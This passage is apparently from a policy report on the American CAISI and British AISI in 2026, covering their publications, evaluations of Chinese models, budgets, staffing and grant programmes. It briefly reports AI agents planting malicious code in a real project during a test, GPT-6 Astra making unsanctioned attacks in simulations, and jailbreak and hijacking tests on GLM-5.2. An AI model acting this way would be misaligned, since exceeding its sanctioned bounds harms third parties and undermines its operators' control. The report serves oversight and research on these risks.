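Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to the national cyber director and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He supported the NSA's involvement and asked only that the centre be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued mostly from competition with China, and did not argue that Americans have a right to know what American models can do.

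Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the wording is ambiguous. Trump mentioned both the threshold and the sharing of assessments in one sentence, then assigned "such a determination" to the director in the next. The phrase more naturally refers to the threshold. On either reading, the passage concerns the classified process and gives the NSA no control over CAISI's own reports.

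### Two evaluations in July

On 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI published another model evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July. Staff found that the Chinese model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that it hacked about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The British institute's tests that month produced similar results.

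The report also contains scores for the strongest American models. These are some of them, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
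| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

CAISI tested the American models with the companies' system-level safeguards switched off, to find out the most they could do. About five weeks after the reported halt, it published the resulting hacking scores for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The published record does not show whether the halt had ended, it had never covered reports on Chinese models, or somebody had made an exception.

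The report does not seem designed to make the Chinese model look bad. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that staff tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, and the model resisted automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American ones. For the mathematics tests, staff used a prompt supplied by the model's developer, Z.ai. Scores would have been 5–10% lower without it. Staff also ran the downloaded weights on their own servers instead of using the company's service, which avoided the confusion Hartford had complained about in the DeepSeek evaluation. The report has no section on political censorship, although the Action Plan had called for such studies.

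The criticisms were mostly about misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI (2026) warned in its online summary that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

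On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI published their joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model Moonshot AI had launched a week earlier. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The timing was useful because nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them.

NIST reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed it once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark six days earlier, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The two institutes called the results preliminary and updated them on 12 August.

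### Guidance in the autumn

The centre's next major publication, in October, was NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, and reports no test results for any model. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around the limits their operator set or implied. The definition covers an agent that breaches a real company's network during a test without anyone telling it to, but not one that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because somebody did instruct it.

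The British institute's accident in July fits the definition well. Nobody had told its agents to plant malicious code in a real software project, and the testers had presumably assumed they would not. Several of the practices also address what went wrong there. Testers should tell agents the bounds of a task, restrict their network access to an approved list where possible, limit how they communicate with one another, and monitor them for unexpected activity. Testers should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the security around them.

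In the guidance, the centre returned to loss of control, which was not among the examples in Lutnick's 2025 remit. He had told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", and by October AI agents had shown that loss of control was one. The centre wrote the guidance with the NSA and CISA, two of the agencies that Trump had put ahead of it in June, so it still had some role in security work.

On 2 November, NIST's cybersecurity programme published a report on a workshop about AI incidents, which it had held in May with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents as future work.

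On 24 November the centre released a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much AI helps a person do a dangerous task. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Findings on particular models? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 assessment | Yes |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Kimi K3 evaluation, with UK AISI | Yes |
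| 16 October | Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA | No |
| 2 November | Report on the incident workshop | No |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | No |

The centre therefore resumed publishing findings on Chinese models for a few weeks, but after August it seems to have published only guidance. NIST's online list of AI news showed no later evaluation as of 5 December, though the list is incomplete because it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which was roughly true of evaluations but not of guidance.

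The centre published no evaluation devoted to an American model in these months or in the year before the halt, so the public lost little of the information it had been getting about American models. The greater loss may be what the centre could have reported as those models became more dangerous. Americans learned from a foreign government, for example, that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

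### Changes of director

The centre also kept losing its directors. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed him after four days. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Chris Fall succeeded him and defended "independent, rigorous measurement science" in a statement quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

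Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Reuters, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Because of the turnover, the centre had no permanent director on 1 August, when the agencies were due to finish the classified benchmarks and the framework for early access. An acting director who also runs the whole of NIST has less time to argue for one small centre and less reason to start a dispute over its reports. The turnover does not show that anyone altered a finding.

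### The new name

On 29 September, Trump explained the change of term by arguing that "artificial" described the technology badly. He called the technology "superior intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI soon afterwards.

The centre kept the same remit under its new name. Each of the six duties on its page has a counterpart in Lutnick's statement of June 2025. Nobody seems to have revised the text very carefully, because NIST still listed the "Department of Defense", which Trump calls the Department of War in his June order.

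The mission statement's unchanged text doesn't reflect most of what happened in 2026, though. It still gives the centre a duty to "lead" evaluations of American and adversaries' systems, although other agencies have since taken charge of the classified hacking tests.

### The reporting line to the White House

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The same month, Reuters reported that officials from the testing centre were to move to the White House.

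On 8 November the Associated Press added that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The AP did not name the office or establish whether the White House could change or delay the centre's results, or would only hear them sooner.

The Associated Press reported an argument that the arrangement could help the centre, because being closer to Trump might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The June order is good evidence for this view, because it shows how little say the centre had when the White House divided up the work. In September Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check that they do. The centre could do this checking,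 and companies would find it harder to ignore testers whose findings went straight to the president's staff.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The administration's policy relies on companies regulating themselves, so a report that a leading American model was dangerous would be awkward for it. But officials might welcome a harsh report on Anthropic's models if they removed Burns partly because they disliked the company. Outsiders who saw only the reports that officials chose to release could not rule out either bias.

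So far there is more evidence of harm from the new reporting line than of benefit. But the reporting line cannot have caused the June halt in publications, because it was introduced months later. In June the centre answered only to the Commerce Department, and that formal independence did not protect its publications, so ending the new arrangement would not protect them either.

An institute's distance from the head of government may matter less than whether it habitually publishes its work or has a duty to. The British institute is moving closer to the prime minister too, yet Burnham still had its directors' alarming letter published. The Associated Press drew a comparison with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Those researchers also work for the executive branch, but they are expected to publish.

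### The bill to put the centre into law

The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill that would give the centre a legal basis. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would keep it within NIST but rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also let the commerce secretary study whether to make the centre a separate agency within the department.

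Its duties would be close to the present ones, with some additions. The director would evaluate American and foreign frontier systems, work on defences against jailbreaks and tampering, and help NIST develop voluntary standards, including for interpretability. The director would also assess whether companies follow those standards. Developers could agree to both classified and unclassified tests, so the centre would regain a role in work that Trump gave to other agencies in June. It would publish its own definition of a "covered frontier system" within 180 days, which might not match the NSA's.

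The bill would also create formal channels for the influence that supporters hope to get from the reporting line. The director would join interagency White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

The bill would do less for publication. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, and would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. An administration that wanted to prevent publication could still replace the director, as it replaced Burns.

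Information from a developer would also stay confidential unless the developer agreed to its release. Depending on how lawyers read that clause, a company might be able to block publication of results from a model it had shared before launch, while the maker of a downloadable Chinese model could not. The centre's published evaluations could therefore remain as one-sided as they are now.

The commerce secretary would report each year to one House and one Senate committee on the centre's budget, priorities and staffing gaps, on how American AI systems compare with those of adversaries, and on new capabilities that might affect national security. The secretary would not have to include the results for each model.

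The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the $10 million that Congress allowed for 2026, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" for so many duties. He proposed an amendment to make it $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call. The bill would let the centre hire up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside normal civil-service pay rules, and Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift that limit. The centre would have no regulatory powers, and its legal basis would expire after five years.

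Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also drafted a wider bill that would give the centre a legal basis, set rules on frontier safety and limit state AI laws. The limits on state laws may make the bill harder to pass, since many people who want a stronger federal testing body would not give up state laws to get one.

Less has happened in the Senate, where the previous attempt to protect the institute failed in 2024. Budd asked the administration to let the centre publish but did not propose a law requiring it to. If the House bill has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

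## What research do the institutes pay outsiders to do?

The British institute and its partners awarded outside researchers over £27 million in the first round of a single grant programme, the Alignment Project, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. That is more than the $20 million a year that the House bill would authorise for all the American centre's work.

### Reasons to fund research elsewhere

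An institute with little more than 100 technical staff cannot employ a specialist in every subject it might need. Grants let it reach people who would never join, such as scientists at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, who know how accidents happen in dangerous industries.

Grants also let the institute try out a subject without hiring a team that it would have to disband if the early projects produced nothing useful.

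A third reason is to bring in people who have never worked on AI. AISI argues that progress on alignment "won't come from one discipline alone", and few economists or cognitive scientists would think to apply to a government security institute.

Funding outside research also takes up the institute's staff time, because staff have to read the applications and advise the winners. Senior researchers were already stretched. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving recalls that about 20% of his technical advice there ended up being on alignment, because he was also helping most of the other research teams.

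### The Systemic AI Safety grants

Sunak's government announced the institute's first grant programme, worth £8.5 million, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Computer Weekly reported that the grants would support research on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, and on ways to benefit from AI.

AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explained that the risks of AI depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised AISI that same month for neglecting this. The grants partly answered the criticism, but AISI was paying others to study AI in use and still mostly tested models itself.

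Labour opened the programme to applications in October. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, Peter Kyle said he wanted to speed up the adoption of AI and that this depended on public trust. The money would come in stages, starting with £4 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The institute planned to spend this on about 20 grants of up to £200,000, and hoped to fund larger projects later with the remaining £4.5 million.

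Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the competition. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profits to 82. An expert panel then assessed those for merit and likely impact, and the institute picked 20. The process was extensive for £4 million, but it let the young institute draw on the judgement of people who knew hospitals, courts and telephone networks.

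The winners included:

- researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, who would study how AI-generated disinformation could cause public disorder after a security incident;
- Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham, who would work out how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, a subject the institute came to know at first hand in July 2026;
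- a team from Southampton, University College London and Queensland, who would look for ways to stop AI systems working out where people are from their photographs.

The photograph project is one of at least two on privacy. The institute had stopped naming privacy among its own subjects by February 2024, so outside researchers were studying something its staff had largely left alone. None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination, but titles are weak evidence, and the projects on judges' use of AI or on local government may well touch on both.

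The programme already covered more than the topic in its name. The University of Oxford received money to study how an AI system should choose between two options when neither is clearly better, which is close to alignment research. Several other teams would study whether groups of AI agents cooperate or collude.

The institute had renamed itself the AI Security Institute by the time it announced the winners. The planned second phase appears to have lapsed. In the summer of 2025 the institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants to apply to the Alignment Project instead, but that was a poor fit for projects such as training trade unionists to spot the risks of AI at work.

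### The Challenge Fund

The UK government launched the £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after it renamed the institute. Its *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presented the fund as part of the institute's "renewed security focus" and stressed misuse and the protection of critical infrastructure.

The institute wanted to fund a wider range of topics than the headline suggested. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists them as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Only safeguards research is mainly about misuse, and societal resilience could still include the kind of work that the systemic grants had supported.

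Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants sent in a short proposal, and shortlisted applicants then worked on a full one with a research sponsor from the institute's staff. The process was meant to take eight to ten weeks.

This was quicker than organising 150 reviewers, and it probably produced proposals the institute could use. It also gave staff more influence over the research, since an applicant whose sponsor works on safeguards has good reason to propose something the sponsor will like.

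The institute wanted to pay only for research that would not otherwise happen. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because applicants have an incentive to say they need the money.

At these sizes, £5 million would pay for between 25 and 100 projects. The government promised to announce the first projects within 12 weeks. The institute's grants page that summer gave the number of systemic awards but no number or list for the Challenge Fund, so it didn't show which of the four subjects had won the most awards. The institute was still advertising the fund in July on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site.

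### The Alignment Project

The third programme, at more than £15 million, was much larger. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced it on 30 July 2025. The partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Kyle said that alignment had been central to the institute's work "since day one", though its early publications were mostly test results.

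AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two problems, control and alignment. Control means preventing an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, and alignment means designing a system that does not try to.

The institute then grouped these questions by academic discipline, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most experimental, so that a mathematician or a psychologist could go straight to problems in their own field. Learning theory may help predict what behaviour a system will settle into during training. Game theory covers how competing systems behave, which matters for the debate method that the institute's alignment team favours. Cognitive scientists know how people reason and make mistakes, and any method with a human judge depends on that knowledge. The agenda also includes information theory.

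Work in each of these fields depends on work in the others. A debate might have a safe equilibrium, a state in which neither debater gains by changing its strategy, but the method would be useless if training never reached that state in practice, so both the game and the training need research.

*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, an outside comment, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical". I think the emphasis makes sense for grants to universities, which have plenty of good theorists but much less computing power than AI companies. The institute warned readers not to judge a subject's importance by how much detail it received, since the institute had written most about the areas it knew best.

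Most awards were to be between £50,000 and £1 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that the institute funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. Applicants at a webinar raised the concern that six months is hardly enough time to recruit a researcher, let alone prove a difficult theorem, and the institute agreed to let them build recruitment time into their plans.

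### How the institute chose 60 projects

AISI received more than 800 funding applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute judged each application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. It shortlisted 101, gave them sponsors, and funded 60.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* kept sponsors off the final panel so that they would not argue for proposals they had helped to write. But the alignment team and Irving had already made most of the rejections, removing about 700 applications in the initial review, compared with 41 at the later stage. The planned timetable allowed one week for the initial review, or more than 100 applications a day. Staff may have taken longer, but such a fast review favours applicants whose ideas are easy to recognise, which is awkward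 for a programme meant to attract newcomers.

The institute described three of the winning projects in some detail.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also records the source of its information so that it can distinguish facts from opinions. One risk is that the two components could learn to pass each other information that a human reader would miss.

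Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. One of their subjects is the developer's ability to decide what an AI system remembers. Employers cannot make employees forget something, so this control may offer ways to influence an AI system's behaviour that have no equivalent in human institutions.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the training process. Developers train a model with an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its results. Many sets of numbers can give good results, and it is hard to predict which set current optimisers will find. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and try to steer training towards aligned solutions that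 are more complex than the misaligned alternatives. If it works, it could help with one of the gaps in the alignment team's own plan, the question of whether training converges on the behaviour the theory predicts.

### The second round

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the 60 grants in February 2026 and promised a second round that summer. The institute told researchers the same, but by August it had changed its website to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

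It did not explain the change there, but the people who ran the programme had left. In June, Irving and two colleagues from the alignment team joined researchers from the alignment organisation Timaeus to found a non-profit called Resolution, and more of the team was due to follow. One of the three, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led the Alignment Project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The existing grants also had to be managed. The institute had told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsors, which means about 60 calls a month for 60 projects. The departures are therefore the most likely explanation, though a lack of money may also have contributed.

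Resolution soon had far more money than the programme its founders had left. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an award from an American philanthropic funder, with $52 million dependent on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, the full grant is about £119 million, more than four times what the British coalition gave to 60 projects. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project took nearly seven months from its launch to announce its awards.

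Governments still have a reason to fund alignment research, even if philanthropists can do it faster and on a larger scale. Resolution will spend most of its money on its own staff, and it does not plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. It admits that it may take experienced researchers away from other groups. An economist at Yale with an idea about AI and memory would still need a funder that makes grants to universities. The institute still had an alignment team in October, so it could run another funding round, and the £120 million in the autumn Budget might pay for it.

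### Where the grant money went

| | Systemic AI Safety grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Main subject | AI's effects on society | Security, control and resilience | Alignment and control |
| Total | £8.5 million planned, £4 million at first | £5 million | £27 million |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | £50,000–£1 million |
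| Applications | Over 300 | – | Over 800 |
| Awards | 20 | – | 60 |
| Average award | At most £200,000 | – | About £450,000 |
| Share of the £40.5 million total | 21% | 12% | 67% |

If the institute spent only the first £4 million on systemic safety, the shares become 11%, 14% and 75%. The average for the Alignment Project is rough because the total may include computing credits as well as cash. The success rate was about 7% in both programmes with published figures.

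The subjects of the grants broadly match the institute's remit when each programme began. The systemic grants date from when the institute still had "Safety" in its name and a wide interest in society, and the Challenge Fund followed the turn to security. Alignment fits less well, because Kyle's letter of February 2025 only kept loss of control in the remit, yet five months later alignment was the subject of the institute's largest grant programme.

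Ministers justified all three programmes with the familiar argument about trust and adoption. That argument supports all three subjects equally well, so it does not explain why one of them got two-thirds of the money.

A better explanation is that outside funders were willing to pay for alignment. The project grew from £15 million to £27 million because new funders joined, and even the original sum was not all British public money. The systemic grants had no comparable group of outside backers. The 67% therefore partly reflects what companies and philanthropists care about, and shouldn't be read as the government's own ranking of the risks.

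### AI companies as funders

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon back the Alignment Project. The institute tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it is taking research money from companies whose products it has to judge. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total and would fund 12 average awards.

The institute had good reason to accept the new funders' £12 million. After the first review, Irving wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the programme was £13–17 million short. There is also some justice in making companies pay to solve a problem they are helping to create.

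I worry that companies would prefer research that makes their next model easier to sell over research that suggests they should not build it. I doubt they would veto projects outright, but researchers who hope for more funding may choose their questions to suit them, and the institute may hesitate to criticise a donor it wants to ask again. Resolution's founders gave a similar reason for staying outside the companies: "We might need to yell."

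OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the institute chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. This is believable for the first round, because the government announced OpenAI's contribution five months after applications closed and the company is unlikely to have shaped the questions. The institute also promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Researchers own what they invent with a grant, but they must give the Alignment Project a free licence to use it.

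The rules still allow funders to influence the research. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so even if OpenAI stayed out of the selection, another company could take part. The institute also told applicants that limits on publication would depend on the source of the money and the type of project. Start-ups may get venture capital in return for a stake in the company, and an investor may want to keep a discovery secret.

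Some funders have openly set conditions on their money. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's contribution of up to $1 million was for Canadian research only, according to CIFAR, the research organisation that handled it. That condition is harmless. A company could ask for a harmful one, although there is no public sign that any has. The institute could remove most of the doubt by publishing which funder paid for which project and guaranteeing every grant holder the right to publish everything except dangerous details.

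Bias could also come from advisers' ties to other groups. Bengio, who founded LawZero, and a researcher at Google DeepMind are both on the expert board that advises the Alignment Project on its direction. Nothing suggests that Bengio had a say in LawZero's grant. The field is so small that a board without such ties would probably have little expertise.

Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the companies' money to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The computing credits seem a stronger example of that dependence than cash, which researchers can spend anywhere. A researcher who builds an experiment on Amazon's machines may find it hard to continue when the credits run out.

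### What the American centre does instead

The American centre has no grant programme like these, and with a budget of about $10 million a year it could hardly afford one. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project alone was worth $7.5 million.

Under Biden, the institute had some influence over research funding from others, such as the about $11 million that governments and charities promised at the international network's first meeting for research on synthetic content.

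NIST itself can make much larger awards. In December 2025 it gave $20 million to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, to set up two new centres. One will use AI to make American factories more productive, and the other will protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Both will develop AI agents and encourage their use. They will also do some evaluation of adversaries' use of AI and the danger of relying on insecure systems.

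This award should not be counted as research that CAISI bought, because NIST said that the agreement built on CAISI's partnerships but not that CAISI would choose or supervise the projects. The award does show that lack of money only partly explains the missing grants, since NIST had money for outside work on AI and spent it mainly on adoption and industrial strength. It used existing resources to give the two centres an amount equal to twice CAISI's annual budget, and it was planning to spend up to $70 million over five years on an institute for AI in manufacturing.

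The centre relies on agreements that do not involve grants. In 2026, according to NIST, it signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing data without revealing it. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise but cannot pay its partner. OpenMined's skills could be useful for testing, because developers do not want to share their models, or testers their questions.

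The centre's voluntary agreements with AI developers also cover joint research. The centre works with other agencies on evaluating AI systems before agencies buy them. One of these is the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government.

These arrangements cost the centre little, and a partner that puts in its own money is likely to take the work seriously. But they only support research that someone else already wants to do and can pay for. AI developers are natural partners because they have money and an interest in testing. The arrangements don't suit a sociologist who wants to study how AI affects warehouse workers but has no money to contribute and nothing the centre needs.

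## How far do money, staff and access to models decide what is studied?

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical expert costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the American centre's $10 million a year would pay for about 28 experts if it spent the money on nothing else. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The American centre has too few people to carry out all the duties in its remit.

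### What each body has to spend

The table uses financial years, which start in April in Britain and the previous October in the United States. The American staff figures are upper limits, calculated from IFP's cost per expert and assuming no other spending.

| Year | Body | Budget | Source | Technical staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | UK | £100m announced for the Taskforce | Government | 1 in June 2023, 23 by February 2024 | Isambard-AI supercomputer announced |
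| 2024–25 | UK | – | DSIT | About 30 in May 2024 | – |
| 2025–26 | UK | £66m | DSIT | Over 100 | Priority on public machines worth over £1.5bn |
| 2026–27 | UK | £60m planned, before the October Budget | DSIT, then Cabinet Office | Over 100 | As above |
| 2024 | US | $10m | Congress | At most 28 | – |
| 2025 | US | About $15m | Congress and a federal loan | At most 43 | – |
| 2026 | US | About $15m | Congress and a federal loan | At most 43 | Own servers for open-weight models |
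| 2027 | US | $27m requested | Congress, if it agrees | At most 77 | – |

Part of the £100 million in the first row was for purposes other than testing. The Taskforce had 14 researchers by autumn 2023, according to a ministerial answer republished on the site Parallel Parliament.

In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30 to "maintain current operations". That was £6 million less than the year before, and inflation would reduce its value further. Before the October Budget added £120 million, the institute would probably have had to shrink an existing team to pay for a new one.

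The $10 million and $15 million figures for the American centre are both right. Congress provided $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also had a $10 million loan, covering only 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. IFP counts half of the loan in each year, which gives $15 million. The loan was for testing models' dual-use capabilities and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely, so it favoured evaluations and security from the start.

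The figure of about $100 million is an estimate of need. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill on the centre, told a hearing in July 2026 that it would eventually require close to that much each year. IFP reached a similar figure, $84 million, by costing the tasks in Trump's Action Plan:

- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards;
- $13.7 million to run tests and monitor progress in AI;
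- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries;
- $3.5 million to bring technical experts into government.

The rest would pay for management, support staff, contractors and computing. Computing would cost nearly $6 million, more than half of what Congress now gives the centre in total.

IFP wants a larger centre, and it relied partly on interviews with evaluation organisations, which may also want one. Even so, it may have underestimated the cost, because it assumed that a test could run for years without a major update. The British institute's hardest hacking range did not last nearly that long.

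The claim that Britain spends eight times as much as the United States comes from the Associated Press story on ABC News. The ratio is right if you compare the planned £60 million, about $80 million, with the $10 million from Congress. Counting the loan lowers it to just over five. The New York Times gave a British figure of £360 million, but this is probably a total for several years, since DSIT's plans for 2025–26 to 2029–30 add up to £306 million.

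If Congress grants the $27 million that the administration requested for 2027, and Britain spreads its extra £120 million over three years, the ratio will change again, with Britain spending about five times as much as the United States.

### What a small budget leaves out

IFP also estimated that a minimal centre would cost $26 million a year. It would test American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write basic standards, but would have no capacity to work with DARPA on interpretability and control.

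The centre could not have afforded to join the DARPA programme even with nearly twice its actual budget, which is a plausible reason why NIST left the programme out of its March 2026 briefing. The centre ended up doing very little alignment work, and its budget could explain this without anyone having decided against such work.

But money does not fully explain the choice of research. The administration's request for 2027 includes $16 million for new work, earmarked for rapid tests of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assessments of progress in AI. It could have set aside a small part for alignment or societal impact. More money on these terms would expand the existing portfolio without adding either subject.

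### Pay and hiring

The two bodies offer almost the same salaries. The New York Times reported that British staff below senior level can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for the American centre, which is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. The American centre can pay senior researchers more, but only under special hiring rules.

AI companies pay far more than the institutes do, and many of the British institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the July hearing that the people the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped they would come for "tours of duty", a phrase some British staff also use for their own jobs.

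Staff who stay only briefly can do some kinds of research better than others. A security engineer can build a hacking test in a few months and leave it for colleagues to run, but an alignment theorist may need years to prove anything useful. The British institute already ran into this problem when staff left its alignment team in June 2026.

The pay gap should also be smaller in fields such as criminology and psychology, where researchers probably get fewer offers from AI companies than machine-learning engineers do. Societal-impact research should therefore be among the easier subjects to staff. The British institute has such researchers, but the American centre has published almost nothing in the field. As salaries are so similar, the remit is the more likely cause of this difference.

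Borrowing staff from other agencies shifts the American portfolio towards weapons risks. IFP expects the centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with agencies that already employ the experts, such as the Energy Department. Other agencies can also lend it staff without charge. A centre with little money has good reason to choose subjects for which another agency pays the specialists. Few agencies have specialists to lend for research on users' emotional reliance on AI.

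The 2025 cuts at NIST also made recruitment harder. It is unclear how many of the dozens of people NIST fired worked at the institute. Congress did not reduce the institute's $10 million in funding, and the institute kept or replaced enough staff to finish its large DeepSeek evaluation by September. The lasting damage may have been to its appeal as an employer, since the government could never match the companies' pay and could no longer promise much job security.

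### What a company has to provide

To test a closed model before release, an institute needs a lot of help from the model's developer. It needs access early enough to run the tests and report any problems, and usually a version with the safeguards switched off. Its staff also need permission to break the terms of service when they attack the safeguards, and for some questions they need to see the model's written reasoning.

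The time available affects which methods the institute can use. Even brief access can produce a useful result. The New York Times reported that the institute's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Uplift studies take far longer, so the most informative evidence about misuse is the hardest to get before a release.

Computing is less of a constraint for the British institute. It has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers, but it can use them to test a closed model only if the developer agrees to connect the model to the tests.

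### What the agreements cover

By May 2026 the American centre had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated the ones it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the newer agreements provide for reviews before release. The public cannot easily compare the terms because the Commerce Department took its description of the new agreements offline.

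With five agreements, the centre can compare rival American models better than it could with two. The agreements do not require it to publish the comparison or give the rest of the government access to the models. IFP reported that CISA still did not have Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

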